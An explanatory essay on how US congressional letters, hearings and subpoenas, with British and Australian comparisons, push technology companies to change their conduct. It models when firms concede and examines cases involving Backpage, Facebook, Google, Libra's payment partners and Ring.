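# How Much Informal Legislative Pressure Changes Technology Companies

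## What legislators can do to a company without passing a law

Informal legislative pressure is any attempt by legislators to change a company's conduct by means other than passing a law. Legislators write letters, ask for documents, hold hearings, issue subpoenas (formal orders to testify or hand over records) and open public inquiries. Sometimes they introduce a bill mainly to warn a company that a law might follow. These tools differ in legal force, from letters, which a company may ignore, to subpoenas, which can lead to a criminal trial if defied.

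It is often hard to tell what the pressure achieved. In April 2015 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began an 18-month inquiry into human trafficking on Backpage, a classified advertising website. The company resisted, and the Senate turned to contempt proceedings for the first time in 21 years. Backpage shut down at least its adult advertising before its executives appeared at a hearing. *How Your Member Can Use Oversight to Tackle Corporate Power*, a memo for congressional staff from the American Economic Liberties Project, attributes this to the Senate's scrutiny. That may be right, but the group campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and it also notes that local authorities had pursued Backpage for years without success. The company may instead have used the hearing as a convenient time to shed one of its many legal troubles.

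### Letters and requests

The mildest tool is the oversight letter, in which legislators question a company or ask it to act, usually by a deadline. Any member of Congress can send one, and no law requires the company to reply. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) explains that members may investigate on their own initiative but generally lack a committee's compulsory powers. The Justice Department similarly holds that a federal agency may choose whether to answer an individual member's letter, and that the member cannot enforce the request through a subpoena or contempt proceeding. That opinion concerns agencies, but a private company presumably owes an individual member no more than an agency does.

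Senior members of the minority party also lack the power to compel answers from companies. In 2026 Frank Pallone, the ranking member (the most senior minority-party member) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked more than two dozen companies what personal data they collect and how they set prices. Yet *TMT Companies Should Prepare for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley to its telecommunications, media and technology clients, treats such inquiries as a serious risk. A minority member's letter carries more weight if its author becomes committee chair after the next election.

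A committee's request for documents or a briefing is also voluntary, though here a subpoena may follow. The Congressional Research Service describes these informal contacts as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Committees prefer them because they are quicker, and many recipients comply in part or in full. Those who hold back often worry that their information won't stay confidential. The American Economic Liberties Project warns staff that companies may resist because Congress does not have to follow the confidentiality rules that bind the other branches. Some companies welcome a "friendly subpoena", which gives them legal cover to hand over material they would otherwise have to protect.

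### Subpoenas, contempt and testimony

A subpoena turns the request into a legal duty. Committees and subcommittees can issue one on subjects within the jurisdiction their parent chamber gave them, but individual members cannot. Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee, which pursued Backpage, let the chair issue one without the ranking member's consent. A company therefore has more reason to take an early letter seriously when it comes from a House chair than when it comes from most Senate chairs.

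A company that thinks a subpoena is improper generally cannot ask a court to block it in advance. It has to refuse, wait for Congress to act, and raise its objections then. Under an 1857 statute, wilful refusal is a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. Congress can refer the case, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents. A chamber can instead ask a federal court to order compliance, and defying that order is contempt of court. The Senate did this in 2016 against Carl Ferrer, Backpage's chief executive, and in the last Congress it approved a suit against the chief executive of Steward Health Care. Unlike the Senate, the House has no statute authorising such suits and relies on court decisions that remain open to dispute. Each chamber can also arrest and detain a defiant witness itself, but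 neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

At hearings, executives appear before the committee in person. A witness under oath who wilfully lies about a material matter commits perjury if enough members are present (two for a House committee and one for almost all Senate committees). Most statements to committees are unsworn, but a separate statute makes wilful false statements to a congressional investigation a crime with or without an oath. Both offences carry up to five years in prison, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring a case.

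These laws punish lies about facts. An executive who sincerely promises a senator a new safety feature has not committed perjury if the company drops it a year later. The committee cannot enforce the promise either, which greatly reduces the worth of promises made at hearings.

### A bill as a warning

A bill has no legal force until Congress enacts it, but its text can show a company what it could lose. On 16 November 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill on arbitration clauses, the contract terms that send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. When a minor has suffered harm online, the bill would stop companies from relying on clauses agreed before the dispute. The next day, the senators' subcommittee held a hearing on child exploitation on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Hawley accused Roblox of using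 such clauses to keep young victims out of court.

Roblox conceded nothing in the reply that Mollenkamp quoted in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026). A spokesperson listed existing protections, including age checks for chat and restrictive default settings for users under 16, and argued that a company's safety record can't be judged by its legal position on arbitration. A same-day statement is weak evidence of whether the pressure worked, since a company that plans to make concessions may prefer to do so later and more quietly.

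### Britain and Australia

Committees of the British House of Commons can also summon witnesses and demand papers, but with weaker sanctions. The House last fined anyone in 1666, so an executive who ignores a summons risks little more than a finding of contempt and bad publicity. But the government normally has a majority in the Commons, so ministers who accept a committee's recommendation can usually turn it into law, which the chair of a congressional committee cannot promise. Ministers can also set up a statutory public inquiry, a formal investigation outside Parliament with legal power to compel evidence.

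Australia's Parliament has firmer formal penalties. Under a 1987 Act, either house can imprison a person for up to six months for contempt or fine a corporation up to 25,000 Australian dollars, a trivial sum for a large platform. Governments often lack a Senate majority, so Senate committees can pursue inquiries that ministers would rather avoid.

### How many letters and hearings are there?

The best available figures mostly concern agencies. Reynolds and Maehr (2023) of the Brookings Institution, in *How Partisan and Policy Dynamics Shape Congressional Oversight in the Post-Trump Era*, classified the hearings and publicly released letters of congressional committees in 2021 and 2022. Oversight of the executive branch accounted for 19% of hearings and 32% of letters in the House, and for 13% and 20% in the Senate. These figures count only inquiries that targeted the federal government, so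 inquiries into companies are grouped with the remaining hearings and letters, including hearings on bills and nominations. The data also exclude letters from individual members, which are the easiest kind to send.

One trend relevant to companies is that non-legislative hearings make up a growing share of committee work, though their number has stayed fairly constant since the 1980s. Party leaders have taken control of which bills advance, and committees have responded by exercising more of their influence through oversight.

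### Section 230 and the Kids Online Safety Act

Two pieces of legal background explain why so much of this pressure falls on online platforms. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress enacted in 1996. It protects online services from liability for publishing what their users post, and sometimes for restricting access to it. A person defamed on a social network can generally sue the user who posted the statement but not the network.

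Legislators have long wanted to change how platforms moderate content. Some bills would push platforms to remove more harmful material, while others would discourage them from removing lawful speech. The Congressional Research Service, in *Social Media* (2025), lists letters and hearings among Congress's options but says they "may or may not" lead companies to make sufficient changes.

The other is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill from Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would place a "duty of care" on platforms, a legal obligation to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. Critics object that this duty could lead platforms to suppress lawful speech, contrary to the First Amendment.

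In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies" on listed harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and states could pass stricter laws. Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously, but the two chambers would still have to settle their differences, as Hagen noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). Congress has enacted neither bill, so a federal duty of care remains a real possibility for platforms but is not yet an obligation.

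### Four views of the pressure, and four tests

Supporters of informal pressure think it moves companies faster than legislation can. The American Economic Liberties Project cites TransDigm, a defence contractor that agreed to repay $16.1 million in excess profits after a House hearing in May 2019. The example is a good one, but the inquiry began with a congressman's letter in March 2017, so the money took more than two years to arrive. TransDigm's customer was also the government itself, which gave Congress leverage it lacks over a social network. The group chose its cases to encourage congressional staff, and it acknowledges that preparation matters. It contrasts the 2020 antitrust hearing with the 2018 appearance of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, after which one headline described him as outwitting Congress.

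Sceptics think much of this is for show. At a House hearing in December 2021, the Republican Adam Kinzinger complained that Congress asks companies nicely, holds hearings and warns of new laws, "and nothing gives". He conceded that lawmakers "nibble around the edges", usually when a major news story breaks. If so, some changes that look like responses to Congress may be responses to press coverage.

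Pressure may also work only when a law looks likely. Companies would then be responding to regulatory threat, the belief that a law or penalty will follow if they do not change, and a hearing would matter only as a sign of that threat. This would fit Kinzinger's complaint. In *Congress can't get its act together on Big Tech*, Carpenter (2021) noted that Congress had passed just 65 bills that year, and a company could reasonably discount warnings from such a body. The insulin case is harder to explain this way, because the American Economic Liberties Project credits Senate hearings in 2019 with price cuts before any bill had reached the floor, though drug makers may well have feared one.

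The remaining objection to informal pressure is that it works too well. Americans call it jawboning when officials use persuasion or threats, rather than law, to steer private companies. A company that removes posts to please a senator may silence people without any vote, hearing or court ruling. Republicans and Democrats both raise this objection, usually about each other. Republican committee chairs have investigated government influence on content moderation, while Democrats have opened inquiries into whether the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, influenced stations that dropped late-night programmes the president had criticised. Most of these complaints concern the executive branch, and courts set some limits on such pressure, but the objection applies to legislators too.

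These views disagree partly about values and partly about facts. Four tests help with the facts:

- *Attribution*: did pressure cause the change? If Backpage's lawyers had already told it to drop adult advertising, the senators deserve little of the credit.
- *Depth*: is it a default change, which applies to every user unless they switch it off, or an optional tool, which protects only those who find it and switch it on? Automatic limits on a 14-year-old's account go deeper than a parental dashboard that few parents open.
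- *Durability*: is the change still there? A platform that bans a type of advert after a hearing and readmits it two years later fails.
- *Effect*: did it reduce harm? Closing Backpage's adult section protected victims only if traffickers did not simply move their adverts to another site.

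## Why a company might give way when no law requires it

Legislators can rarely force a company to change without passing a law, but refusing them can still cost more than agreeing. Part of that cost comes from regulatory threat, and the rest is the damage that public criticism does by itself. As an inequality, a company changes when

Δp × L + R > C

- Δp is how much the change lowers the chance of a law or penalty.
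- L is the loss that the law or penalty would bring.
- R is the other losses the company avoids by changing, such as departing users, advertisers, staff or investors.
- C is the cost of changing, including lost revenue.

A company that acts for the sake of the first term is engaged in pre-emptive self-regulation: it adopts rules voluntarily to make a law less likely or milder. (A milder law would reduce L, which the inequality ignores for simplicity.)

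Δp measures how much a company's concessions would change the chance that a law will pass, not the chance itself. It is zero if Congress is certain to legislate, or certain not to, whatever the company does. A company has the most reason to make concessions when the outcome is in doubt and its own conduct could change it.

### A worked example

Suppose a social network expects a child-safety law to cost it $2 billion. Senators want the company to stop sending notifications to teenagers at night, which would cost it $40 million a year in advertising revenue. Its executives think a year of the new policy would lower the chance that the law passes by one percentage point, which is worth $20 million to them. The policy would also end a run of bad publicity that costs the company $30 million a year. The change is therefore worth $50 million and costs $40 million, so the company makes it.

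A year later, the senators and the newspapers have moved on to another subject. Keeping the policy now lowers the chance of a law by only half a percentage point and avoids only $5 million in other losses.

| Per year | Under scrutiny | After attention fades |
|---|---|---|
| Δp × L | $20m | $10m |
| R | $30m | $5m |
| Total benefit | $50m | $15m |
| C | $40m | $40m |
| Net gain from the policy | $10m | −$25m |

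The company will now drop the policy unless reversal itself costs more than $25 million. Reversal might cost more than that, because doing it openly could bring the senators and reporters back, so a company in this position may prefer to weaken the policy quietly, for instance by turning a default into an option.

### Three predictions and a complication

If this reasoning is right, companies should make cheap changes first. If the network could instead offer parents an optional switch for night-time notifications for $2 million, and this placated critics half as well, the benefit would be $25 million and the net gain $23 million, more than twice the gain from the default change. This is one reason to expect companies to introduce optional tools, such as Instagram's "take a break" reminder, before new defaults. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019)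 reaches a similar result in a model of companies threatened with tougher disclosure rules. The companies disclose more, but mostly an amount "just sufficient to deter regulation".

Changes should also cluster when a law looks possible and a company's conduct is under scrutiny. They should fade when the threat lifts, at least where the cost recurs every year. If the company has already paid most of the cost, as with a rebuilt age-check system, the change may last because reversing it saves little.

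But a law usually covers a whole industry. Suppose four similar networks could together lower the chance of the law by one percentage point, each contributing a quarter of a point. Each company's contribution is worth only $5 million to it. With the $30 million of other losses it avoids, acting is worth $35 million, less than the $40 million cost, so none acts. Yet if all four acted, each would be $10 million better off. Economists call this free-riding, because each company hopes the others will pay to prevent the law.

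Evidence from credit cards fits this. Ellison and Wolfram, who study drug prices, cite research by Stango (2000) on threatened legislation to cap card interest rates. Larger issuers were more likely to cut their rates, and when one announced a cut, its competitors' share prices rose too.

Free-riding matters more because efforts by only some of an industry's companies may not work. In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A lone company's concession may therefore have a Δp close to zero.

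### Drug prices and the Clinton health plan

The best-documented test outside technology comes from American drug makers. Merck publicly promised in 1990 to raise prices no faster than inflation, and no other major company followed. Then Bill Clinton won the presidency on a promise of health reform, and in the spring of 1993 leaks suggested that his task force would propose price controls. Drug company shares fell by more than 40% relative to the market over the year in which the administration drew up its plan, so investors evidently thought the expected loss was very large.

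By March 1993 nine companies had made price pledges, and the industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for an antitrust exemption so that it could enforce a common limit. It wanted auditors and a way to deal with companies that exceeded the limit, measures that would make sense if its main worry were free-riding. The department refused on 1 October.

To test whether politics moved drug prices, *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) ranked companies by how much they had to lose from regulation. One measure was the remaining life of their patents, since a company whose patents expire soon has less future profit to protect. The other was the share of revenue from drugs used mainly by the elderly, because the government could readily control those prices through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The paper then compared list prices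 for 106 top-selling drugs and, separately, the prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics.

In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 list-price changes fell between 4.15% and 4.25%. No other six-month period from 1989 to 1996 had such a concentration. Companies that sold more to the elderly were more likely to choose a change in this range, although the result is only weakly significant when the model includes both measures. In 1992, these companies had tended to make larger increases. Patent life made no clear difference to whether a company chose a change in this range, though companies with longer-lived patents increased their political donations more.

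The timing fits the theory well, and so does how little the concession cost the companies. Consumer price inflation had not been above 4.0% since July 1991, so a 4.2% price increase exceeded the inflation rate the industry had mostly cited. The only relevant figure that matched 4.2% was the rise in drug makers' own prices during 1992. The clustering was also much weaker in the prices buyers paid than in published list prices. Ellison and Wolfram acknowledge that the companies may have been mostly interested in "window dressing", though they think the coordination had some effect on real prices.

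The evidence fits the decay prediction less well. Clinton's plan, which dropped price controls before its launch, had failed by September 1994, yet Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected companies later sped up their price increases. Perhaps companies feared that a sudden catch-up would revive the issue. Price increases may also have slowed partly because of changes in the industry or in demand, which could explain the general slowdown but not the odd clustering at 4.2%.

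Evidence from oil companies also gives some support to the timing prediction. Erfle and McMillan (1990) studied the price shocks of the late 1970s and found that large American producers were more likely to lower the price of home heating oil, relative to oil sold to power stations, when the evening television news was covering the crisis heavily. The study is harder to interpret, however, because the coverage could have been a response to prices.

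### Toxic chemicals and carbon reporting

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that campaigners may accept a voluntary change because winning a law is expensive. For example, if a strict pollution law would be worth $10 million to local residents but would cost them $4 million in organising and lobbying, a voluntary cut in pollution worth slightly more than $6 million to them is enough to keep them from campaigning for the law. The companies meet a weaker standard, and the residents are no worse off than if they had fought and won.

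The model implies that cheaper organising doesn't always help campaigners win voluntary cuts. If organising is very expensive, companies need not do anything. As it gets cheaper, they offer larger cuts. But if it becomes too cheap, heading off a law may cost them more than fighting it, and voluntary cuts can stop altogether. As with the Δp point, a company gains nothing by trying to prevent a law it can't prevent.

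Maxwell and colleagues tested the basic idea on American manufacturers' releases of 17 toxic chemicals between 1987 and 1992. Total releases fell by 40%, although they say no regulation required it. They used each state's membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and adjusted for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. States with more members had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped.

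The effect is modest. The average state had about two members per thousand residents, and one more per thousand went with releases roughly 5% below the average rate. The downward trend shared by all the states lowered releases by about 9% of the average rate every year. A growing federal threat and better technology may each account for some of this trend.

Membership is also an imperfect measure of Δp. Members of conservation groups are customers and neighbours as well as potential lobbyists, so companies in those states may have been protecting their reputations. Investors mattered too. Companies first had to publish their toxic releases in 1989, and Hamilton (1995) found that the stock value of the reporting firms fell by $4.1 million the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies with the largest falls later cut their releases more than their industry peers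 did. Maxwell and colleagues treat both findings as consistent with a greater threat of regulation, but the findings are equally consistent with R.

The model also assumes that voluntary pollution control is binding, for example because a company has built it into its factory. Maxwell and colleagues note that it would otherwise have "no commitment value and thus no strategic effect". This matters for technology companies because a platform can undo most safety settings with a software update. Campaigners who expect a reversal have reason not to settle for a voluntary change, and if they do settle, the company has less reason to keep the change.

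A later case supports the predictions about timing and cost, though the pressure came from a regulator. Congress failed to pass a major climate bill in 2010, and in June 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would limit emissions from power stations. Lily Hsueh's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) compares how much the world's 500 largest companies disclosed about their carbon emissions from 2011 to 2015. American and foreign companies had similar disclosure scores until 2013, after which the American scores rose faster. American companies that already had a climate manager were about twice as likely to take part as those that didn't.

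Hsueh attributes this to the low cost of disclosure for companies that already had the staff. Another possible explanation is that companies that hire climate managers care more about the climate. The plan never took effect, so the threat alone seems to have increased reporting, though reporting emissions is much cheaper than cutting them.

### What hearings do to federal agencies

None of these studies isolates the effect of a hearing. The largest attempt to do so concerns government agencies. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) collected 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies between 1991 and 2012, ranging from poor accounting to lax enforcement, from official watchdogs' reports and editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. For each, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year and whether the criticism came up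 again the following year.

Committees don't choose their subjects at random, so a raw comparison would mislead. Feinstein paired each infraction that had a hearing with one that did not, matching them on the two-year Congress, type of subject, press attention, kind of agency, and how closely the politics of the agency, committee and chamber aligned. Infractions that had a hearing recurred 33.3% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the others, a relative difference of about 18.5%.

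This is decent evidence that hearings have some effect, but the matching cannot account for everything that leads a committee to pick a subject, such as donors' interests. "Recurrence" also means that one of the sources repeated the criticism, which is not quite the same as the agency failing to fix the problem. The estimated fall in recurrence was 14.6% for the most politically charged subjects, which are the most like those of a televised hearing with a technology executive, and it was not statistically significant.

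A single hearing can also have mixed results. After more than a hundred deaths linked to faulty Firestone tyres, Congress ordered the road safety agency to build a database of defects and to require tyre-pressure warnings in new cars. The agency missed both deadlines, and members of a House subcommittee criticised it for the delays at a hearing in February 2002. It finished the first phase of the database that year, but more than two and a half years after the hearing it was still working on the pressure rule, partly because a court had struck down its first attempt.

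Feinstein presumes that hearings get much of their force from what Congress can do next. Congress can narrow an agency's mission, define its powers in more detail or cut its budget, and the Senate can hold up its nominees. He found that committees hold more hearings when their politics are close to their parent chamber's, which is when a threat of legislation is most believable.

Congress has no such power over a private company. It does not fund Meta, appoint its executives or define its mission, and the yearly budget gives it no regular chance to punish a company that ignores a hearing. Unless the government is a major customer, as it was for TransDigm, a committee has to persuade both chambers to pass a new law, which the president can veto. Feinstein's 18.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often companies give way, and the threat of legislation alone would probably achieve less with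 companies than with agencies. But companies can also lose advertisers and shareholders, a pressure agencies do not face.

### Conviction, rivals and how to tell

The main objection to this is that companies also change for reasons that have little to do with avoiding a law. Executives may believe that a change is right. Maxwell and colleagues list other motives, including reassuring customers about quality and keeping employees happy. Some of these would count towards R, but others would lead a company to act even if it had no critics.

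A company may also want the law. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, describes an Alcoa executive explaining why the aluminium company had testified for mandatory climate legislation. He stressed that any emissions permits should take account of past progress, such as Alcoa's 22.5% cut since 1990. For a company in that position, L may be negative, because the law would cost its competitors more. Maxwell and colleagues exclude this motive by assuming that all companies are identical.

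A company may also give way because it expects a law and wants lenient treatment under it. In the model from *A signaling motive for self-regulation in the shadow of coercion*, companies with high compliance costs regulate themselves early to show regulators how costly the rules would be for them. That reverses the prediction that the companies with the lowest costs move first. Hsueh's carbon results conflict with this model, though they concern only one kind of disclosure.

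These motives leave different traces:

- A company acting from conviction should move before the threat appears and keep the change after it has gone. It should also be willing to bear a substantial cost.
- A company trying to burden its rivals should campaign to make its own practice compulsory, and it should favour rules that suit what it already does.
- A company trying to prevent a law should oppose the bill while pointing to its voluntary changes as proof that no one needs it.

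Even these signs can mislead. Merck pledged to limit its prices three years before the threat peaked, which looks like conviction, but it had more reason than most companies to see the threat coming. Drugs used mainly by the elderly made up 58% of its revenue, against an average of 36%, and its patents had longer to run than most.

Comparing companies is a better way to learn why they give way than guessing at one company's motives. Ellison and Wolfram compared more and less exposed companies, and Hsueh compared companies inside and outside the country that faced the new rule. Most episodes involving technology companies include only a handful of firms, all large and under much the same pressure. In those cases, dated internal documents can be more useful than statistics if they show that a company had approved a feature before a senator's letter arrived. A worldwide launch is weaker evidence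 than it seems that a company believed in the change, because maintaining one version of a product may be cheaper than maintaining a separate one for the country whose legislators complained.

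## Letters from legislators and what followed them

In four well-known cases, a company made a visible change after a legislator's letter. Journalists, campaigners or regulators were also pressing the company around the same time, so the letter's own effect is hard to isolate.

### Thune and Facebook's Trending Topics

On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by several unnamed former Facebook employees that the company had routinely kept conservative stories off Trending Topics, its list of popular news stories, and inserted others that were not trending. The next day John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg.

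The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations* sets out Thune's questions about who approved the list, whether staff had manipulated it, and how Facebook checked that they followed its guidelines. He also asked for a copy of the guidelines and a record of every story staff had removed or inserted since January 2014. He set a deadline of 24 May for all of this and did not ask Facebook to change the product.

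Facebook answered a day early. Its general counsel, Colin Stretch, wrote that a two-week internal investigation had "revealed no evidence of systematic political bias". He conceded that guidance in force before July 2015 might have excluded some popular topics that major news organisations had not covered. He also could not rule out that an individual reviewer had acted from an improper motive, and he outlined changes to guard against this. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations*, Thune thanked the company and said the goal was "transparency – not regulation", which removed most of any regulatory threat Facebook had felt.

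Later that year Facebook removed the human editors from Trending and relied more heavily on algorithms. *Journalism, Terror, and Digital Platforms*, from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, attributes the shift partly to the allegations of liberal bias. Facebook closed the feature in 2018.

Thune can fairly claim credit for the disclosure. He said that Facebook had described its method in far more detail than before and admitted to more human judgement. His influence on the product is less clear. The two-week investigation ended on 23 May, so it must have begun at about the time Gizmodo's story appeared. Facebook also had commercial reasons to reassure conservative users. In eWeek's report, Stretch called suppressing political content "directly contrary to our mission and our business objectives".

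On the other tests, the change was deep because it applied to everyone who saw the list, and it lasted as long as the list did. Its effect on bias is unknown, because the evidence of bias was anonymous testimony that Facebook's own inquiry largely did not support, and the algorithms that replaced the editors may also reflect the biases of the people who write them.

### Schiff and vaccine misinformation

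In February 2019, during a measles outbreak in Washington State, the *Guardian* published several investigations into how Facebook and YouTube steered people towards anti-vaccine material. On 13 February Representative Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote to the chief executives of Facebook and Google, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, asking them to do more about the problem. Schiff chaired the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees spy agencies, so he had little formal power over either company on this subject.

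Facebook quickly said it was exploring whether to remove anti-vaccine information from its recommendations, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook, Facing Lawmaker Questions, Says It May Remove Anti-Vaccine Recommendations*. In its formal reply on 7 March, Facebook promised to use information from American and international health authorities to identify "verifiable hoaxes", such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Dem*. It also said it would try to keep misleading vaccine groups and posts out of its recommendations and adjust Instagram's algorithms.

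Google's reply, from its policy chief Bhatia (2019), mostly described work already under way. YouTube had announced on 25 January that it would recommend fewer misleading videos, including some about vaccines. Bhatia said YouTube was also already denying advertising revenue to anti-vaccine videos under a "longstanding" policy, but Najera (2019), in *Congressional Hearings on Vaccine-Preventable Disease Outbreaks and Anti-Vaccine Sentiment*, lists the loss of advertising revenue among the responses to Schiff's letter. Both accounts may be partly right, because a company can start enforcing an old rule more strictly after a complaint. The clearest new measures in Bhatia's letter were information panels about vaccines and a plan to favour authoritative sources in searches for vaccine videos.

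Facebook, too, had already made a similar pledge the previous July, according to The Hill's *Schiff calls out Facebook, Google over anti-vaccination information*. Its March promises were more specific, but they followed the *Guardian*'s reporting as well as Schiff's letter. Pacific Standard's *How Facebook Helped the Anti-Vaxxer Movement Go Viral* describes medical professionals calling for a crackdown at the same time. Schiff probably sped up changes that the companies were already considering.

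The changes were fairly deep because they altered what everyone saw by default, although Facebook would generally make false posts less visible instead of deleting them. Two years later, legislators complained again. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Committee Leaders Investigate COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Online* (2021) announced letters to Facebook, Twitter and Google about reports that vaccine misinformation was escalating.

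That September, Schiff (2021) told Zuckerberg that Facebook's 2019 answers had "left much still unclear". He objected that Facebook's rules allowed posts its fact-checkers had rated false. He also cited estimates that anti-vaccine accounts had 37.8 million followers on Facebook and Instagram, and that their audiences brought Facebook up to $1.1 billion in revenue.

These figures do not show that the 2019 changes failed. Facebook had promised to stop recommending certain material, not to stop people from seeking it out, and the pandemic greatly increased interest in vaccines. But if the revenue estimate is roughly right, it helps explain why Facebook would rather demote posts than remove whole accounts.

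Facebook removed some prominent anti-vaccine material in August 2021. By then the White House was publicly demanding removals and had raised the possibility of changing Section 230. Duffield (2022) points out in *Jawboning against Speech* that the administration had many other ways to punish Facebook, including an antitrust case already in progress. Schiff had none of these, so he deserves less credit for the later removals than for the earlier promises. In 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, ended at least part of the system he was trying to strengthen, the American fact-checking programme that had supplied the "false" ratings he wrote about.

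### Schatz, Brown and Facebook's Libra currency

In 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a planned digital currency to be run by an association of companies and charities. On 8 October that year, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, two Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the chief executives of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, all prospective members of the association.

*Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office, gives the text of the letter. The senators argued that Facebook had not explained how it would keep criminals and terrorists from using Libra, or how it would protect consumers and the financial system. They linked the project to child abuse images on Facebook Messenger, a connection payment companies would want to avoid. They asked the companies only to "proceed with caution", but warned that joining would bring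 close regulatory scrutiny of "all payment activities", not just those connected with Libra.

All three companies withdrew within days. The Libra project never launched a currency and ended in 2022.

The senators were in the minority and could not order regulators to act, but the warning was serious because the companies' entire business depends on regulators. In the earlier inequality, L covered all of a company's payments revenue, while C was only the loss of a place in an unlaunched project. Bacina (2019), in *US Senate pressure Stripe, Visa and Mastercard to leave Libra*, called the passage a threat. Later lawsuits over legislators' letters raised the question of whether such statements are lawful persuasion or coercion.

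The speed of the withdrawals suggests the letters mattered, but PayPal had left the association the previous Friday, before the senators wrote. The letters cite reports that prospective members were struggling to get details from Facebook. Banking Dive suggested the senators might be betting that PayPal's exit would lead others to reconsider. If so, they were pushing companies that were already close to leaving, and the letters most likely sped up their exit or gave them an excuse for it.

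A letter to Facebook itself achieved less. On 3 July 2019 Waters (2019) warned Zuckerberg and two colleagues that products like Libra could endanger financial stability. As chair of the House Financial Services Committee, Waters had far more formal power than Schatz or Brown, but Facebook continued with the project. David Marcus, the head of its Libra subsidiary, told Congress that the currency would not launch in the United States until lawmakers' concerns had been answered. Libra was not yet ready to launch, so this promise required little of Facebook at the time.

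The companies withdrew from Libra completely, and their withdrawals were permanent, since the project no longer exists. The effect of stopping Libra is harder to assess, because nobody can observe how much crime it would have enabled or how much it would have helped people with poor access to banks.

### Markey and Ring

Amazon's subsidiary Ring makes doorbell cameras. Its Neighbors app let police ask residents for footage, and by August 2019 Ring had partnerships with about 400 police forces. Gizmodo's *Ring's Partnerships with Police Has Senator Demanding Answers* reported that Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, ten questions on 5 September 2019 about how police obtained and used the footage, with answers due by 26 September. Markey wrote again in October.

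Amazon's replies showed that it set no evidence standard for police requests for Ring footage and did not limit how long police could keep the footage. The company would not say whether it planned to add facial recognition. Markey (2025) credits the inquiry with two "modest reforms" by Ring, which made it clearer to users that they could refuse to share footage and stopped proactively forwarding their posts about incidents to police.

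Larger changes came through an audit. According to the Policing Project's *Ring Neighbors Makes Major Changes to Its Interactions With Police* (2021), Ring approached the group, based at New York University's law school, in 2020. By December 2021 Ring had made more than 100 changes to its products and policies. Police requests, which had gone to residents by private email, now appeared publicly in the app. Ring also promised not to admit immigration and federal law enforcement agencies to the service.

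The audit is an alternative explanation for Ring's concessions, but it is not entirely separate from Markey's letters, since Ring sought it within months of receiving them. Markey does not separate the two either. In a June 2022 letter, he thanked Ring for steps taken "in response to my previous letters", and the footnote cites the audit alongside those letters.

Senator Edward Markey also saw that Ring could easily reverse its changes, so he asked it to make a list of them permanent, including the exclusion of immigration agencies. He sought other commitments too, but Ring refused the main ones. According to the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2022), Ring would not rule out voice recognition, stop recording audio by default, or turn on end-to-end encryption by default, which would keep Ring itself from viewing stored videos. Ring had given police footage without the owner's consent 11 times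 that year, citing emergencies. The number of law enforcement agencies on its service had risen more than fivefold since November 2019, to 2,161.

In January 2024 Ring closed the tool that police used to request footage, the feature that had started the dispute. Hadero (2024) reported in *Ring will no longer allow police to request doorbell camera footage* that the company gave no reason. This was more than four years after Markey's first letter and 18 months after his office published Ring's refusals. In the meantime Ring had agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had let staff view customers' videos and left accounts open to hackers. The settlement concerned a different problem, but it was a larger and more recent consequence of Ring's privacy record than any of the letters.

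The closure lasted about 20 months. In September 2025 Ring launched Community Requests, which again lets police ask residents for video (WBUR, 2025). Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, reviews the requests and stores the footage. Ring had announced the Axon partnership that April, calling the new service "privacy-protected". Each request must give a place, a time and an investigation code, and residents can ignore it. Ring says requests appear publicly in the app, so the 2021 reform survived but the 2024 one did not.

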